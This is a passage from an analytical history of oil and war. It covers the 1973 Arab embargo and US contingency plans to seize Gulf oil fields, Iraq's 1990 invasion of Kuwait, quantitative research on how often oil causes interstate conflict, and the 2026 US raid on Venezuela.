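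American drivers queued for hours. Hamilton cites an estimate that the time spent waiting added 12 percent to the cost of petrol in cities in December and 50 percent in March, and even more in the countryside. Price controls made the queues worse. More than a thousand filling stations had closed for lack of fuel by June 1973, months before the embargo. Several European governments restricted driving, and Britain's prime minister asked people to heat only one room of their homes.

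A recession began in the United States in November. Unemployment there rose from 4.9 to 8.5 percent between 1973 and 1975, and the British and West German economies stagnated for three years, according to Joel Darmstadter's article in Resources, *Reflections on the Oil Shock of 40 Years Ago*. Oil was not the only cause, as American wholesale prices for industrial goods were already rising at more than 10 percent a year before the war began.

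Europe and Japan had much more to fear than the United States. The White House's *Emergency Oil Contingency Program* (1973), a memo written three days before the first cuts, estimated that a complete Arab cut-off could remove 10 to 12 percent of the oil used in the United States, about 70 percent in Europe and 45 percent in Japan. Western Europe had at most two and a half months of oil in storage and Japan had about one month, according to a secret government paper now in the CIA's online archive (1973). When Japan decided to go to war in 1941, it had enough oil in storage for about 20 months.

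### Plans to seize the oil fields

James Schlesinger, the secretary of defence, was the American official most eager to use force. In late October he spoke of "putting troops in crucial states to get oil". When Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, heard about this on the telephone, he replied, "He is insane." The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes both remarks. In November Schlesinger told Lord Cromer, the British ambassador, that he no longer assumed that force was out of the question.

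On 21 November Kissinger made a vaguer threat himself, telling reporters that the United States would have to consider countermeasures if the pressure continued "unreasonably and indefinitely". He later wrote that he had ordered studies of possible countermeasures. The threat does not seem to have helped. Saudi Arabia's oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, answered that the Arabs might cut production by 80 percent instead of 25 percent, according to Time's *Energy*. The Saudi foreign minister complained to the American ambassador that Kissinger had made the embargo harder to lift.

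Schlesinger's remarks worried the British, so in December their Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the government, wrote a report on how the Americans might use force. Britain released it at the start of 2004. The committee thought that seizing oil fields was "the possibility uppermost in American thinking", but that the Americans would do it only as a last resort, for instance if Arab-Israeli fighting resumed or the producers imposed new restrictions. It estimated that two brigades, usually a few thousand soldiers each, could take the Saudi fields, one could take Kuwait's and another Abu Dhabi's, as Lizette Alvarez (2004) reported in *Britain Says US Planned to Seize Oil in '73 Crisis*.

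Keeping the fields would be harder. The committee expected an occupation to last as long as ten years, while Western countries developed other sources of energy. The occupation would lead to the "total alienation" of the Arab states (CBS News, *Did Nixon Plot Mideast Invasion?*) and might deeply divide the United States and Europe. Iraq, with Soviet support, might move into Kuwait.

It is hard to tell how close the United States came to doing any of this. Middle East Eye's *British diplomats probed Kissinger on possible use of force against Saudis* reports that in January 1974 Britain's cabinet secretary, John Hunt, mentioned intelligence reports that the Americans had contingency plans to use force or depose governments in the region, though they would not necessarily act on them unless diplomacy seemed to be failing. The historian Victor McFarland (2012), who reviewed a large official collection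 of declassified American papers, found no evidence that the planning went very far or that any proposal for military action reached Nixon. Censors have blacked out part of a key document, so some evidence may be missing. Still, the surviving papers look more like the plans governments make for things they do not expect to do than like preparation for an invasion.

Public talk of invasion peaked after the embargo ended. In January 1975 Kissinger said that the United States might use force if an oil cut-off was "strangling" the industrial world. Several American newspapers and magazines published articles on how to occupy Saudi Arabia, and some argued for doing it just to bring prices down. James Akins, the American ambassador there, told the press that people who called for such a war were criminally insane. He set out his reasons in a long paper, *War for Oil* (Akins, 1975).

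A congressional subcommittee asked the Congressional Research Service whether an invasion could work. The resulting report, *Oil Fields as Military Objectives* (1975), broke the task into five parts. American forces would have to capture the installations intact, hold them for months or years, repair the damage quickly, run everything without the owners' help, and get the tankers home safely. They could easily defeat the local armies, but doing so would not accomplish any of these tasks.

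The main problem was the risk of sabotage. The United States had too few paratroops to take every important site at once, and troops coming by sea would arrive too late. According to the US Navy summary *Vulnerability of Oil Field Facilities*, the wells and pumping stations were scattered over 10,000 square miles. The chairman of Aramco, the company that ran the Saudi fields, thought that wrecking the equipment would take a quarter of the world's oil exports off the market for at least two years. The researchers suspected that this was too pessimistic, since they saw no sign that anyone in the Gulf had laid explosives.

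Guarding the fields afterwards would tie down two to four divisions, or roughly six to twelve brigades, compared with the four brigades that the British expected the initial attack to need. The British committee thought a military confrontation with the Soviet Union unlikely, while the Congressional Research Service called direct Soviet intervention a distinct possibility. A Soviet army would have had to travel 1,000 miles over poor roads and through Iran's mountains, but Soviet bombers could have mined the Persian Gulf before American aircraft arrived, and submarines could have attacked the tankers.

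The United States would also have had to occupy more territory to supply more countries. Saudi Arabia's main fields could have met American import needs. Supplying the European allies too would have meant taking all of Saudi Arabia and Kuwait and most of Iran's oil, and the researchers saw no feasible way to add Japan.

### Why there was no invasion

The targeted countries kept receiving oil. Arab oil went to buyers not under embargo, and oil from elsewhere went to the United States and the Netherlands in its place. Darmstadter concludes that this spared them any major disruption in supply and that the embargo was largely symbolic. Some Arab oil reached American ports directly, on tankers with false papers. Officials in Washington decided not to publish where imports came from, to protect the countries that were letting oil through.

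Rerouting spread the shortage among all importers. A country that bought all its oil from Arab producers would have lost all of it under a fully enforced embargo, but only 7.5 percent if every country shared the loss equally. Darmstadter doubts that there was much loss to share, because he finds OPEC's output essentially unchanged. Hamilton's monthly figures show a clear drop, which might not appear in averages over a longer period. Japan could not get around the embargo of 1941 by rerouting, because the United States, Britain and the Dutch all took part and controlled nearly all the oil it could reach.

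The United States also did not need the oil badly enough to fight for it. The Congressional Research Service judged that the country could survive an embargo by every member of OPEC, the wider group of oil exporters that included Iran and Venezuela. Akins quoted an estimate by the economist Charles Schultze that higher oil prices would cut growth in Americans' consumption per person over the 1970s from 30 percent to 27 or 28 percent. Schultze asked whether that loss was worth a war in the Middle East.

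Japan and Western Europe were much more vulnerable than the United States, but they could not have taken the oil. Japan's forces had neither the transport nor the staying power to fight in the Persian Gulf, and most European armies were little better placed. The United States could have seized the fields but could live without them. The embargo is therefore weaker evidence for peace than it first appears, because it doesn't show what a strong military power would do if it faced a shortage like Japan's in 1941.

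Even so, an invasion would have been unwise. Saudi Arabia's main fields produced about 6.5 million barrels a day, so attacking them to end a shortage of 4.4 million would have put more oil at risk than was missing. War had already caused an oil shortage in 1956, when Britain and France fought Egypt over the Suez Canal. The fighting blocked the canal, saboteurs damaged pumping stations on a pipeline in Syria, and world oil output fell by 10.1 percent, a larger share than in 1973. An invasion would also have been unpopular with American voters so soon after Vietnam. In an April 1975 poll, 58 percent opposed seizing Arab oil fields and 25 percent approved.

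Meierding expects drawbacks much like these to deter states from fighting for oil. In the last chapter of her book, *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, she adds that countries seldom need to fight because they can buy oil instead. She counts the Arab embargo as one of the times when the oil market worked badly. The market still kept oil moving, though at four times the price.

A deal was also possible, because the Arab producers wanted Israel to withdraw from occupied land and could restore the oil supply whenever they chose. Kissinger at first refused to work for a peace settlement until they did. He later gave way and negotiated an Israeli pull-back in the Sinai, and the White House agreed with Saudi Arabia on wording for Nixon's State of the Union address, according to McFarland. The producers lifted the embargo on 18 March 1974, when an agreement between Israel and Syria looked possible,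 although they had achieved much less than they had asked for.

Both sides could wait for a deal. A few more months of embargo would not have crippled the American armed forces, so the United States was under no pressure to attack while it still could, whereas Japan's leaders had believed they were. Saudi Arabia relied on American weapons and feared the Soviet Union. If either side had broken the deal, the other could have withheld oil or diplomatic help again, and neither would have gained a decisive military advantage in the meantime.

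Substitution came too late to help that winter, but it eventually ended the producers' control of the market. Between 1970 and 1985 the Soviet Union, China, Britain, Norway and Alaska together added nearly 12 million barrels a day of production, according to John Kemp of Reuters. Some of this increase would have happened anyway, but high prices made expensive fields in places such as the North Sea worth developing. OPEC's share of world production fell from 52 percent in 1973 to 28 percent in 1985. Consumers also used less oil, especially after the Iranian revolution of 1979 caused a second price shock. In 1986 the price fell from $27 a barrel to $12. If an American army had stayed in the Gulf for the ten years the British expected, it would have left shortly before that fall.

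### Emergency stocks and the International Energy Agency

To prepare for another cut-off, the United States and 15 other large oil consumers signed an agreement late in 1974 to build up emergency stocks, restrain demand in a crisis and share imports. The International Energy Agency began that year as a direct response to the embargo, according to Al Jazeera's *How does the current global oil crisis compare* (2026). France stayed out at first because it thought a bloc of importers would provoke the producers.

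The promise to share was meant to stop exporters from dividing the importers. In 1973 each country had been tempted to make its own arrangements. President Georges Pompidou told Kissinger that France, with almost no oil of its own, could not endure years of "worry and misery" waiting for the Arabs to change their position. The United States was tempted to keep its own oil and leave its allies to manage, since it would suffer less that way. An agreement made before a crisis makes it harder for either country to back out during one, and an exporter has less to gain from singling out a country if others will make up part of that country's loss.

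Net oil importers in the International Energy Agency must now hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. If a country imports all its oil, such a stock lasts three months when every delivery stops. If it loses only 7.5 percent of its supply, as the average country did in 1973, the same stock could fill the gap for 1,200 days, or more than three years, provided that the oil can leave storage fast enough. That is long enough to negotiate, find other suppliers and start replacing oil.

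The protection is weaker when a larger share of the world's oil stops flowing, as in the Iran war of 2026, when members agreed on the largest stock release in the agency's history. It also depends on oil being easy to store. Electricity is much more expensive to store, and no grid has close to 90 days of it in reserve, although power stations can stockpile coal, gas or uranium.

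## Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990: oil wealth, debt and a failed bargain

In the summer of 1990 Iraq had more oil than it could use, but oil prices were so low that the country could not pay its debts. Its president, Saddam Hussein, had borrowed heavily to fight Iran, and he blamed Kuwait for keeping prices low. On 1 August, Iraqi and Kuwaiti officials were still negotiating over sums that Kuwait could have afforded. Iraqi troops crossed the border the next day.

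### What low prices cost Iraq

The war with Iran lasted from 1980 to 1988 and won Iraq very little. Estimates of Iraq's debt after the war vary, partly because Iraq and the Gulf monarchies disagreed about whether their wartime aid counted as loans. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (Chardell, 2023) gives $26 billion, plus $40–50 billion owed to the Gulf states. The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily for Friday, 20 July 1990* put the debt to non-Arab lenders alone at $45 billion. A common estimate of the total is $80 billion. Iraq earned $13.3 billion from oil in 1989, half as much as before the war, so a debt of that size equalled about six years of oil income.

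The world oil price then fell from $20 a barrel in January 1990 to about $14 in June. Iraq complained that every dollar off the price cost it $1 billion a year, according to *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010), a collection of recordings that American forces captured in 2003. That was about right, since Iraq produced 3.3 million barrels a day, or 1.2 billion a year, and used some of that at home. A lasting fall of $6 would therefore have cost it about $6 billion a year, nearly half of what it had earned from oil in 1989.

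Iraq could not make up the loss by selling more oil, because it was already pumping about as much as its equipment allowed. In June it banned imports of nearly 80 kinds of goods, including some food and clothing. The CIA still expected Iraq's payments abroad to exceed its income by at least $4 billion that year.

### The quarrel with Kuwait

Iraq complained mainly that Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates were producing more than their OPEC quotas. Kuwait exceeded its quota by 300,000 barrels a day. The Emirates exceeded theirs by a million, but they had no border with Iraq. Kuwait believed that cheap oil would lead people to use more of it and discourage the search for substitutes. It could wait for those benefits because it had about $70 billion invested abroad.

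Iraq also accused Kuwait of stealing $2.4 billion worth of oil from Rumaila, a field that straddles the border. MEES's *'Ali Khalifah Repudiates Iraq's Oil Accusations Against Kuwait* (1990) reports that Kuwait's finance minister replied that Iraq had been draining Kuwaiti oil. Saddam thought that Iraq had defended the whole Gulf against Iran and should not have to repay its neighbours for helping. In January 1990 he asked Kuwait's emir to cancel a debt of $8 billion and give Iraq another $10 billion. The emir refused. A Kuwaiti speaker at the Washington Institute, an American research group, later said that his country had given Iraq $30 billion and never called it a loan. However, Woods and colleagues report that Kuwait had a reason not to cancel the debt, because it hoped to trade it for a settlement of other disputes.

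In late June Saddam told his advisers that Kuwait did not understand words and that Iraq would have to use "another language". His government drew up one plan to seize two Kuwaiti islands and a strip along the border, and another to take the whole country. On 10 and 11 July the Gulf oil ministers met in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, and promised to respect their quotas. The oil price rose by about $1.50. A few days later Kuwait's minister said that from October his country would again pump as much as it wanted.

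Iraq then made its accusations public and moved tens of thousands of soldiers to the border. On 25 July Saddam summoned the American ambassador, April Glaspie. According to the Iraqi transcript, printed in The New York Times' *Excerpts From Iraqi Document on Meeting with U.S. Envoy* (1990), he told her that $25 a barrel was not a high price and that the next talks, in Jeddah, would be a formality before deeper negotiations in Baghdad. Two days later OPEC raised its target price from $18 to $21. The Baghdad talks never took place. Iraq's vice president returned from Jeddah late on 1 August, complaining that the Kuwaitis would not compromise, and Saddam and his advisers decided to invade that night.

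In January Iraq had asked for $18 billion, about a quarter of Kuwait's foreign investments, and money is easy to divide. But neither side could rely on the other to keep a deal. Kuwait could pump less oil in July and more in October, as its minister had said it would. Iraq could take the $18 billion, spend it on its army and return with new demands. In February Saddam had reportedly told other Arab leaders that he would "know how to take" the money he needed if the Gulf states did not give it to him.

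### Energy to use and energy to sell

Japan went to war in 1941 to get oil for its ships and aircraft, whereas Iraq wanted the income from oil. Low prices hurt a country that lives by selling energy, so a glut can be as dangerous as a shortage. Emergency stocks and synthetic fuel would have helped Japan, but not Iraq, which needed a higher oil price, new loans or debt relief.

Conquest also works less well for getting income than for getting oil to use. A country that captures an oil field can burn the oil even if other countries disapprove, but it can only sell the oil if others are willing to buy. On 6 August the United Nations Security Council banned trade with Iraq and occupied Kuwait, so Saddam could sell neither Kuwait's oil nor most of his own.

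### Greed, desperation or fear

Simple greed, a common explanation for the invasion, does not account for why Iraq attacked in 1990. Kuwait was small, and it had been rich and weakly defended for decades. Iraqi leaders had claimed some or all of it since the 1930s. The political scientist Gregory Gause makes this objection to the usual accounts of Saddam's wars, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Devil Made Him Do It*. Iraq did stand to gain from the invasion, since taking Kuwait would double its oil reserves, and Iraqi forces looted the country thoroughly. On a recording from September 1990, Saddam scolds officials for staying in Baghdad while Kuwaiti warehouses full of goods were burning.

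Debt and falling oil prices better explain why Iraq invaded when it did. Woods and colleagues conclude that Saddam acted "largely out of economic and political desperation". Five days after the invasion he told his colleagues, "We were not going to stay starving". But Lawson points out in *Rethinking the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait* that occupying the whole country was out of proportion to Iraq's grievances and an inefficient way to change Kuwait's oil policy. Saddam himself had favoured a more limited operation until late July.

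Chardell thinks Saddam changed his mind because of the United States. From November 1989 Saddam said repeatedly that the decline of the Soviet Union would leave America without a rival for about five years, and that it might use the time to take control of Gulf oil. He also expected Israel to bomb Iraqi weapons plants, as it had bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. According to the memoirs of Wafiq al-Samarrai, then deputy head of military intelligence, Saddam told aides in March 1990 that Kuwait was pumping too much oil as part of an American plot to weaken Iraq before an Israeli attack. In Chardell's account, Saddam took all of Kuwait to break up the plot and gain leverage over its supposed leaders.

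Saddam was wrong about American policy. The Bush administration was trying to improve relations with Iraq, and a banking investigation and a quarrel between departments had held up the farm credits Iraq wanted. But he seems to have sincerely believed in the plot. Israeli military intelligence, which had no reason to excuse him, told the British ambassador that he did. Working from captured Iraqi records, the historians Hal Brands and David Palkki also found a lasting fear of the United States. Ibrahim Al-Marashi (2012), reviewing their article, notes their point that Saddam took joint American and Kuwaiti military exercises in 1989 as a sign of conspiracy.

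These findings weaken a popular theory that Glaspie gave Saddam a "green light" by telling him her government had no opinion on his border dispute with Kuwait. He was unlikely to trust such an assurance from a government he thought was plotting against him. American officials had also told Iraq much the same thing at least twice in the previous week.

The recordings do not prove that fear was the main motive. In mid-July Izzat Ibrahim, the vice president, spoke privately about a Kuwaiti conspiracy with Israel and the West as if it were fact. But in the same speech he said that publicising it would give Iraq "a legitimate excuse" to act. Saddam's choice of the larger plan is also ambiguous, since it would give Iraq more oil as well as more leverage.

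Saddam expected American power to fade by the mid-1990s, so he should have waited until then, when Iraq would be in a better position to take on Kuwait. But he and his foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, doubted that the regime would survive another five years. Saddam told the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat that he would have preferred a different time but had no choice, and Aziz later said that the alternative was to "gradually get eaten up".

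Money was a large part of that fear. Saddam told Glaspie that if Iraq's army grew weaker, Iran might resume the war and Israel might feel encouraged to attack. Iraq's financial desperation is hard to separate from its fear of a plot, because a poorer Iraq would also be less secure. The belief in a plot did the most to ruin the chances of a deal. If Kuwait was acting for Washington, Iraq could not trust its promises to pump less oil, and no payment would remove the danger.

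### The exception to Meierding's rule

Emily Meierding, who argues that states do not start major wars to obtain oil, treats the invasion as the one real exception. In *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* she calls it an "oil gambit", which a government will attempt only if it believes that its survival is at stake and that foreign oil could save it. It must also have an oil-producing neighbour it can defeat, and have tried every other way of getting more oil or revenue. She expects such attacks to remain rare, whatever the oil price. She also thinks that the American military presence in the Gulf made Iraq's attack more likely, because it strengthened Saddam's conviction that the United States meant to overthrow him.

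The last condition fits Iraq only loosely. OPEC had just raised its target price, and Iraq had not yet held the talks planned for Baghdad. It could also have cut spending on its army or on the big construction projects it had continued throughout the war with Iran. Like Japan in 1941, Iraq had exhausted only the remedies its leaders were willing to accept. If that meets the condition, oil gambits may be somewhat easier to start than Meierding suggests.

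Another reply concerns why such attacks are rare. Meierding stresses how little an invader gains from captured oil fields, although she counts foreign retaliation among the drawbacks. De Soysa, Gartzke and Lie (2011), in *Oil, Blood, and Strategy*, attribute the rarity mainly to outside protection. In their model, big importers would rather buy oil than conquer it, but they will fight to stop any other government from controlling too much of it. On this view, oil states are safe only while powerful customers are willing to defend them.

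That threat did not stop Saddam. He had told Glaspie that American society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. On 7 August he assured his colleagues that bombing had never settled any situation, and that Iraq would "give them hell". Misjudging strength is one of Fearon's reasons for war, and it played a large part in Saddam's refusal to leave Kuwait once American troops began to arrive.

### Why the United States fought

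After seizing Kuwait, Iraq controlled about 20 percent of the world's proven oil reserves. Saudi Arabia, whose main fields lay within reach of the Iraqi army, had about another 25 percent. GeopolX's *The Gulf War* gives these as shares of production, but Iraq and Kuwait together produced only about 5 million barrels a day, or about 8 percent of the world total. That was enough to push up prices for a while. The reserves mattered more in the long run, because they would have given one government growing influence over prices for decades.

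President George H. W. Bush described the invasion as "an unprovoked attack on a small nation", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Bush, on Iraqi TV, Warns Nation Is 'on Brink of War'* (1990). Critics did not believe this was why he sent troops. *From the Editors* (1990), in MERIP's magazine, which was critical of American policy in the Middle East, called the crisis a contest over American control of local resources and over the balance of power after the Cold War.

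The United States fought over who would control the oil and what Saddam might do with the money, not to get oil for its own use. The trade ban it supported took most of those 5 million barrels a day off the market, a loss about as large as the Arab production cuts of 1973, and after the war the fields went back to Kuwait. The Cato Institute's *Do We Need to Go to War for Oil?*, written during the crisis, acknowledged that Saddam would probably spend any new wealth on his army and perhaps on nuclear weapons.

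Oil is therefore hard to separate from the regional balance of power, because it would have paid for Iraq's power. The defence of borders also mattered. Iraq had tried to abolish a member of the United Nations, which helps explain why 33 countries joined the coalition and why the Soviet Union, Iraq's old arms supplier, did not block it. But when Indonesia seized East Timor in 1975, the United States sent no army to drive it out. Without the oil, Iraq would probably have faced condemnation and sanctions rather than a coalition ground force of 676,000.

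### What the war cost Iraq

Saddam had hoped to escape his debts, raise the oil price and gain a better outlet to the Gulf. Soon after the invasion, he gave up much of what he had fought Iran for. He accepted Iran's peace terms and withdrew his forces from its borders, according to documents obtained by Al Majalla, a Saudi-owned magazine.

The coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991 and launched a ground attack on 24 February. It halted the attack after 100 hours, when the Iraqi army in Kuwait had collapsed. The air campaign had wrecked Iraq's navy and much of its air force and infrastructure. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, the kind of sabotage that American researchers had feared in 1975 when they studied a possible invasion of Saudi Arabia. Uprisings then broke out across Iraq, and Saddam crushed them.

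Apart from small sales to Jordan and some smuggling, Iraq exported no oil until December 1996. At its 1989 rate of earnings, the lost sales cost it more than $80 billion, about as much as the debt it had been trying to escape. It also had to pay $52.4 billion in compensation through a United Nations commission, nearly three times what it had asked Kuwait for in January 1990. Iraq made the last payment in 2022, nineteen years after another American-led invasion removed Saddam from power.

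## How often energy has caused war: the evidence across many conflicts

Discussions of wars over oil almost always cite Japan in 1941 and Iraq in 1990, but these two cases don't show how common such wars are. Researchers have tried to measure this by examining whole lists of conflicts, oil exporters and oil discoveries. Their estimates range from no wars in a century to as many as half of all wars since 1973, mostly because they disagree about what counts as a war for oil.

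### Counting wars for oil

Meierding (2020) gives the lowest estimate, in *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*. She counted 180 occasions between 1912 and 2010 when countries fought over territory that had oil or gas, or that they believed did. These ranged from Turkish jets entering Greek airspace to the two world wars. She then sorted the conflicts by what the countries were fighting for.

| Type | What happens | Number, 1912–2010 |
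|---|---|---|
| Classic oil war | A country starts a severe conflict in order to obtain oil | None |
| Oil gambit | A government that fears for its survival seizes a neighbour's oil | 1 (Iraq, 1990) |
| Oil campaign | A country already at war for other reasons attacks an oil region | A few, including those of Germany and Japan in the Second World War |
| Oil spat | Two countries clash over oil briefly, usually without deaths | About 20 |
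| Red herring | Countries fight on oil-bearing territory about something else | The rest, roughly 155 |

Most of the spats were between countries that already disliked each other, such as Greece and Turkey or China and Vietnam, and none grew into a larger war.

She attributes the pattern to four kinds of problems with conquest: invasion (including damage to the wells), occupation, retaliation by other countries and lost investment. Empires once conquered territory for gold, spices, salt and iron. But by about 1912, when oil had become valuable enough to fight over, nationalism had made foreign rule harder and governments had begun to treat conquest as illegitimate. *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* adds that countries avoided classic oil wars both when a barrel cost less than $10 and when it cost more than $145. Water may be similar. Aaron Wolf, whose research she cites, found seven skirmishes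 over water between 1918 and 1994, but no wars.

Her count of zero classic oil wars depends on a strict definition. She points out that oil was not the only motive in any of the conflicts, but hardly any war has only one motive, so the same test would also rule out almost all wars over land, religion or ideology. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait is hard to classify, because she calls it an oil gambit yet also writes that fear of American hostility, "not oil aspirations", prompted it. Someone who thought Iraq's debts mattered more than its fears could read the same documents and count the invasion as a classic oil war.

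### Other ways oil leads to war

Colgan (2013), in *Oil, Conflict, and U.S. National Interests*, arrives at a much higher number. By his estimate, oil has helped to cause between a quarter and a half of the wars between states since 1973, which makes it a leading cause of war. He counts eight ways this can happen:

- A state tries to take oil reserves by force.
- Oil income protects an aggressive leader from opposition at home, so he takes more risks abroad.
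- A civil war in an oil-producing state draws in other countries.
- Oil money pays for insurgents elsewhere, as when Iran funds Hezbollah in Lebanon.
- A state fights to stop another from dominating the oil market, as the United States did in 1991.
- States clash over shipping lanes or pipelines.
- Resentment of foreign workers in oil states helps groups such as al-Qaida find recruits.
- An importer trying to please an oil state blocks cooperation against a common threat.

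Only the first item is a war for oil in Meierding's sense, and Colgan agrees with her that people often exaggerate it. She accepts that states have fought over oil routes and to stop a rival from controlling too much oil. So the two disagree more about which wars to count than about what happened. Neither number measures what matters most for judging the danger of energy shortages, which is how many wars would not have happened, or not when they did, if everyone had had enough energy. Japan's attack in 1941 would probably at least have come later. But most of Colgan's eight routes begin with a country that has plenty of oil to sell, so a large part of the quarter to a half of wars that he links to oil has little to do with anyone running short.

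The second route, sometimes called petro-aggression, has received the most statistical study. Colgan found in earlier work that oil states were 94 percent more likely than others to start wars, according to a summary by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research group. The risk was greatest under revolutionary governments. Leaders who came to power by revolution tend to be risk-takers, and oil income leaves them freer to take risks in dealing with neighbouring countries.

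De Soysa and colleagues reached a partly different result by looking at pairs of states and recording which one started each dispute. They found that oil exporters took part in fewer wars than other countries, and found no evidence that exporters were attacked more often. But exporters did start somewhat more low-level disputes, mainly with countries that had no oil. The researchers attribute this to moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear some of the consequences. An oil state has less reason to avoid minor disputes if large importers will protect it and overlook its minor offences.

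Both findings suggest that oil states provoke conflicts more often than they are targeted, although they differ on whether those conflicts amount to war. According to Kikuta (2026), in *Claimability in International Relations*, later research by Jang and Smith found that the result for revolutionary governments depended on Iran and Iraq. Those two countries fought each other for eight years, and a pattern that rests on them may not apply to other countries. Studies of oil prices also differ. One found more conflict between states when oil was expensive, and another found less.

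### Where the oil is

A list of conflicts can't show whether oil makes conflict more likely, because it leaves out the countries that found oil and stayed at peace. Peace is much more common than conflict. Kikuta studied 2,519 pairs of states that had some political reason to deal with each other between 1946 and 2001. Only 1.6 percent of the observations included at least a military threat, and in 96 percent of the rest, the two states had no recorded dispute.

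Kikuta used records of more than 600,000 exploratory wells to estimate how oil affects the risk of conflict. Companies choose where to drill and may avoid dangerous borders, so simply comparing areas with and without oil would be misleading. But among areas with the same number of wells, which ones have a giant field is largely luck. Kikuta could therefore treat discoveries somewhat like a natural experiment and compare how the risk changed after a discovery with how it changed elsewhere.

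Discoveries in general made no significant difference to the likelihood of military conflict. In areas that two or more states could claim under international norms, for instance because of an old border, an ethnic minority or overlapping rights at sea, a discovery raised that likelihood by 11.69 percentage points, and the effect lasted for decades. The increase is large, but "military conflict" here includes threats and shows of force as well as wars, so the result fits quite well with Meierding's twenty or so spats.

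It is less obvious why states would fight over oil, since it is easy to share. One reason Kikuta offers is that peace can also be expensive. If the prize is again worth 1 a year for ten years, a war that destroys a fifth of it destroys 2 in total. If each side has to spend 0.15 a year on arms to make the other keep to a deal, together they spend 3 over the decade, more than the war would destroy. If a war would settle the matter and let both disarm, there may be no peaceful split that both prefer to fighting. The simple bargaining model misses this because it assumes that keeping the peace requires no spending.

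Money may not be the main reason, though. Discoveries in contested areas led to larger armed forces but did not increase the states' fuel production or government revenue. Companies are reluctant to build expensive platforms that a neighbour might attack. Kikuta also thinks that people come to see a field as national property that no government may give away, which makes the oil politically hard to divide even though it is easy to divide in practice. A comparison of two gas fields in the East China Sea, Pinghu and Chunxiao, supports this explanation.

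The risk of conflict between two countries also varies with how far their oil fields are from the border they share, according to a 2015 study by the economists Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner. Conflict was more likely when one country had oil, and more likely still when that oil was near the border, because an attacker could reach it without conquering the rest of the country. When both countries had oil, the risk was higher if one country's fields were near the border and the other's were far from it. The country with the distant fields has little oil to lose if the border moves, and a lot to gain from its neighbour.

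Colgan expected attempts to seize oil mainly in empty land and disputed waters such as the South China Sea, because the wells there have no hostile population around them. In *Dangerous Development*, LaSpisa (2025) argues that states are more likely to make new claims to an area in the years after an offshore discovery. Most of these claims are diplomatic and fall far short of war.

### Does running out make war more likely?

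*A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2011) gives the clearest theoretical reason to fear scarcity. In its model, one country owns a limited stock of a resource and sells it to another. The buyer can arm and invade. If it does, it gets part of the remaining stock and the war destroys the rest.

The result depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which people cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is below 1, purchases fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises, so total spending rises as the resource runs down, and the smaller supply is worth more than the larger one was. For oil, the economists cite estimates of 0.01 to 0.1 in the short run, and higher, but still below 1, in the long run.

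In a one-year version, suppose a country buys 100 barrels of oil at $10 each. It could seize the field instead and pay nothing, but the fighting would destroy a fifth of the oil. Its gain is the bill it avoids, minus what the lost oil was worth to it. The table shows this gain when oil is plentiful and when half of it is gone, both for demand that responds weakly to price (an elasticity of 0.5) and for demand that responds strongly (an elasticity of 2).

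| Elasticity | Barrels available | Price | Bill avoided | Value of the oil destroyed | Gain from seizing the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | $10 | $1,000 | $250 | $750 |
| 0.5 | 50 | $40 | $2,000 | $500 | $1,500 |
| 2 | 100 | $10 | $1,000 | $211 | $789 |
| 2 | 50 | $14.14 | $707 | $149 | $558 |

If raising an army and fighting costs $1,000, the country buys its oil at first, whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2. It attacks by the time half the oil is gone if the elasticity is 0.5, but never attacks if it is 2.

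Private oil companies make this worse in the model. Each is too small to affect the chance of war, so none has a reason to leave oil in the ground to keep the peace. If they expect an invasion, they pump faster to sell their oil first, which uses up the stock and brings the invasion forward. Regulation by the exporting government, the remedy economists would usually suggest, can sometimes prevent the war by slowing production. But the government cannot bind itself to a long-term contract, so the buyer has to stay armed to get good terms. If staying armed costs enough, regulation can cause a war that an open market would have avoided.

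The result in this example depends heavily on how much oil the war destroys. If the war destroyed half the oil instead of a fifth, seizing the field would bring no gain at an elasticity of 0.5, however scarce oil became. In 1975, American researchers feared that sabotage would cause this kind of destruction in Saudi Arabia.

Substitution changes the result even more. Suppose the country could make synthetic fuel for $15 a barrel. Oil could then never cost more than that, and seizing the last 50 barrels would be worth only $600. The gain would never reach the $1,000 that the war costs. Substitution is probably the main reason to doubt that scarcity leads to war as reliably as the model implies. Oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74 without a war to seize the fields, and by the mid-1980s consumers and rival producers had responded strongly to the higher prices. The model also includes only two countries,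 so no third country can defend the victim.

The idea that countries go to war over resources fits some older conflicts better. Acemoglu and colleagues mention the War of the Pacific, which Chile fought against Bolivia and Peru from 1879 to 1884 over deposits of guano, a valuable fertiliser. Chile won, and its treasury grew by 900 percent. Conquest could be very profitable then, which is consistent with Meierding's view that oil became important too late for conquest to pay off like this.

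### Venezuela in 2026

On 3 January 2026, American special forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The United States had already seized two oil tankers in 11 days to put pressure on him, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University. Hours after the raid, President Trump said that Venezuela had stolen oil from the United States, and that the United States would "take back the oil". He later said he would personally control the income from Venezuelan oil sales, and his energy secretary said this would continue "indefinitely".

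The raid tested Meierding's 2020 claim that great powers would not fight wars to obtain oil. Ten days later she responded in a short article, *Explaining Trump's Oil Grab* (Meierding 2026), calling it shocking that the United States would break the norm against conquest explicitly for oil. She then goes through her four costs. The United States avoided the cost of invasion by attacking Maduro's compound, air defences and a few other targets while leaving the oil industry undamaged. It reduced the cost of occupation by keeping its forces offshore. Other governments protested, but none was both able and willing to punish it.

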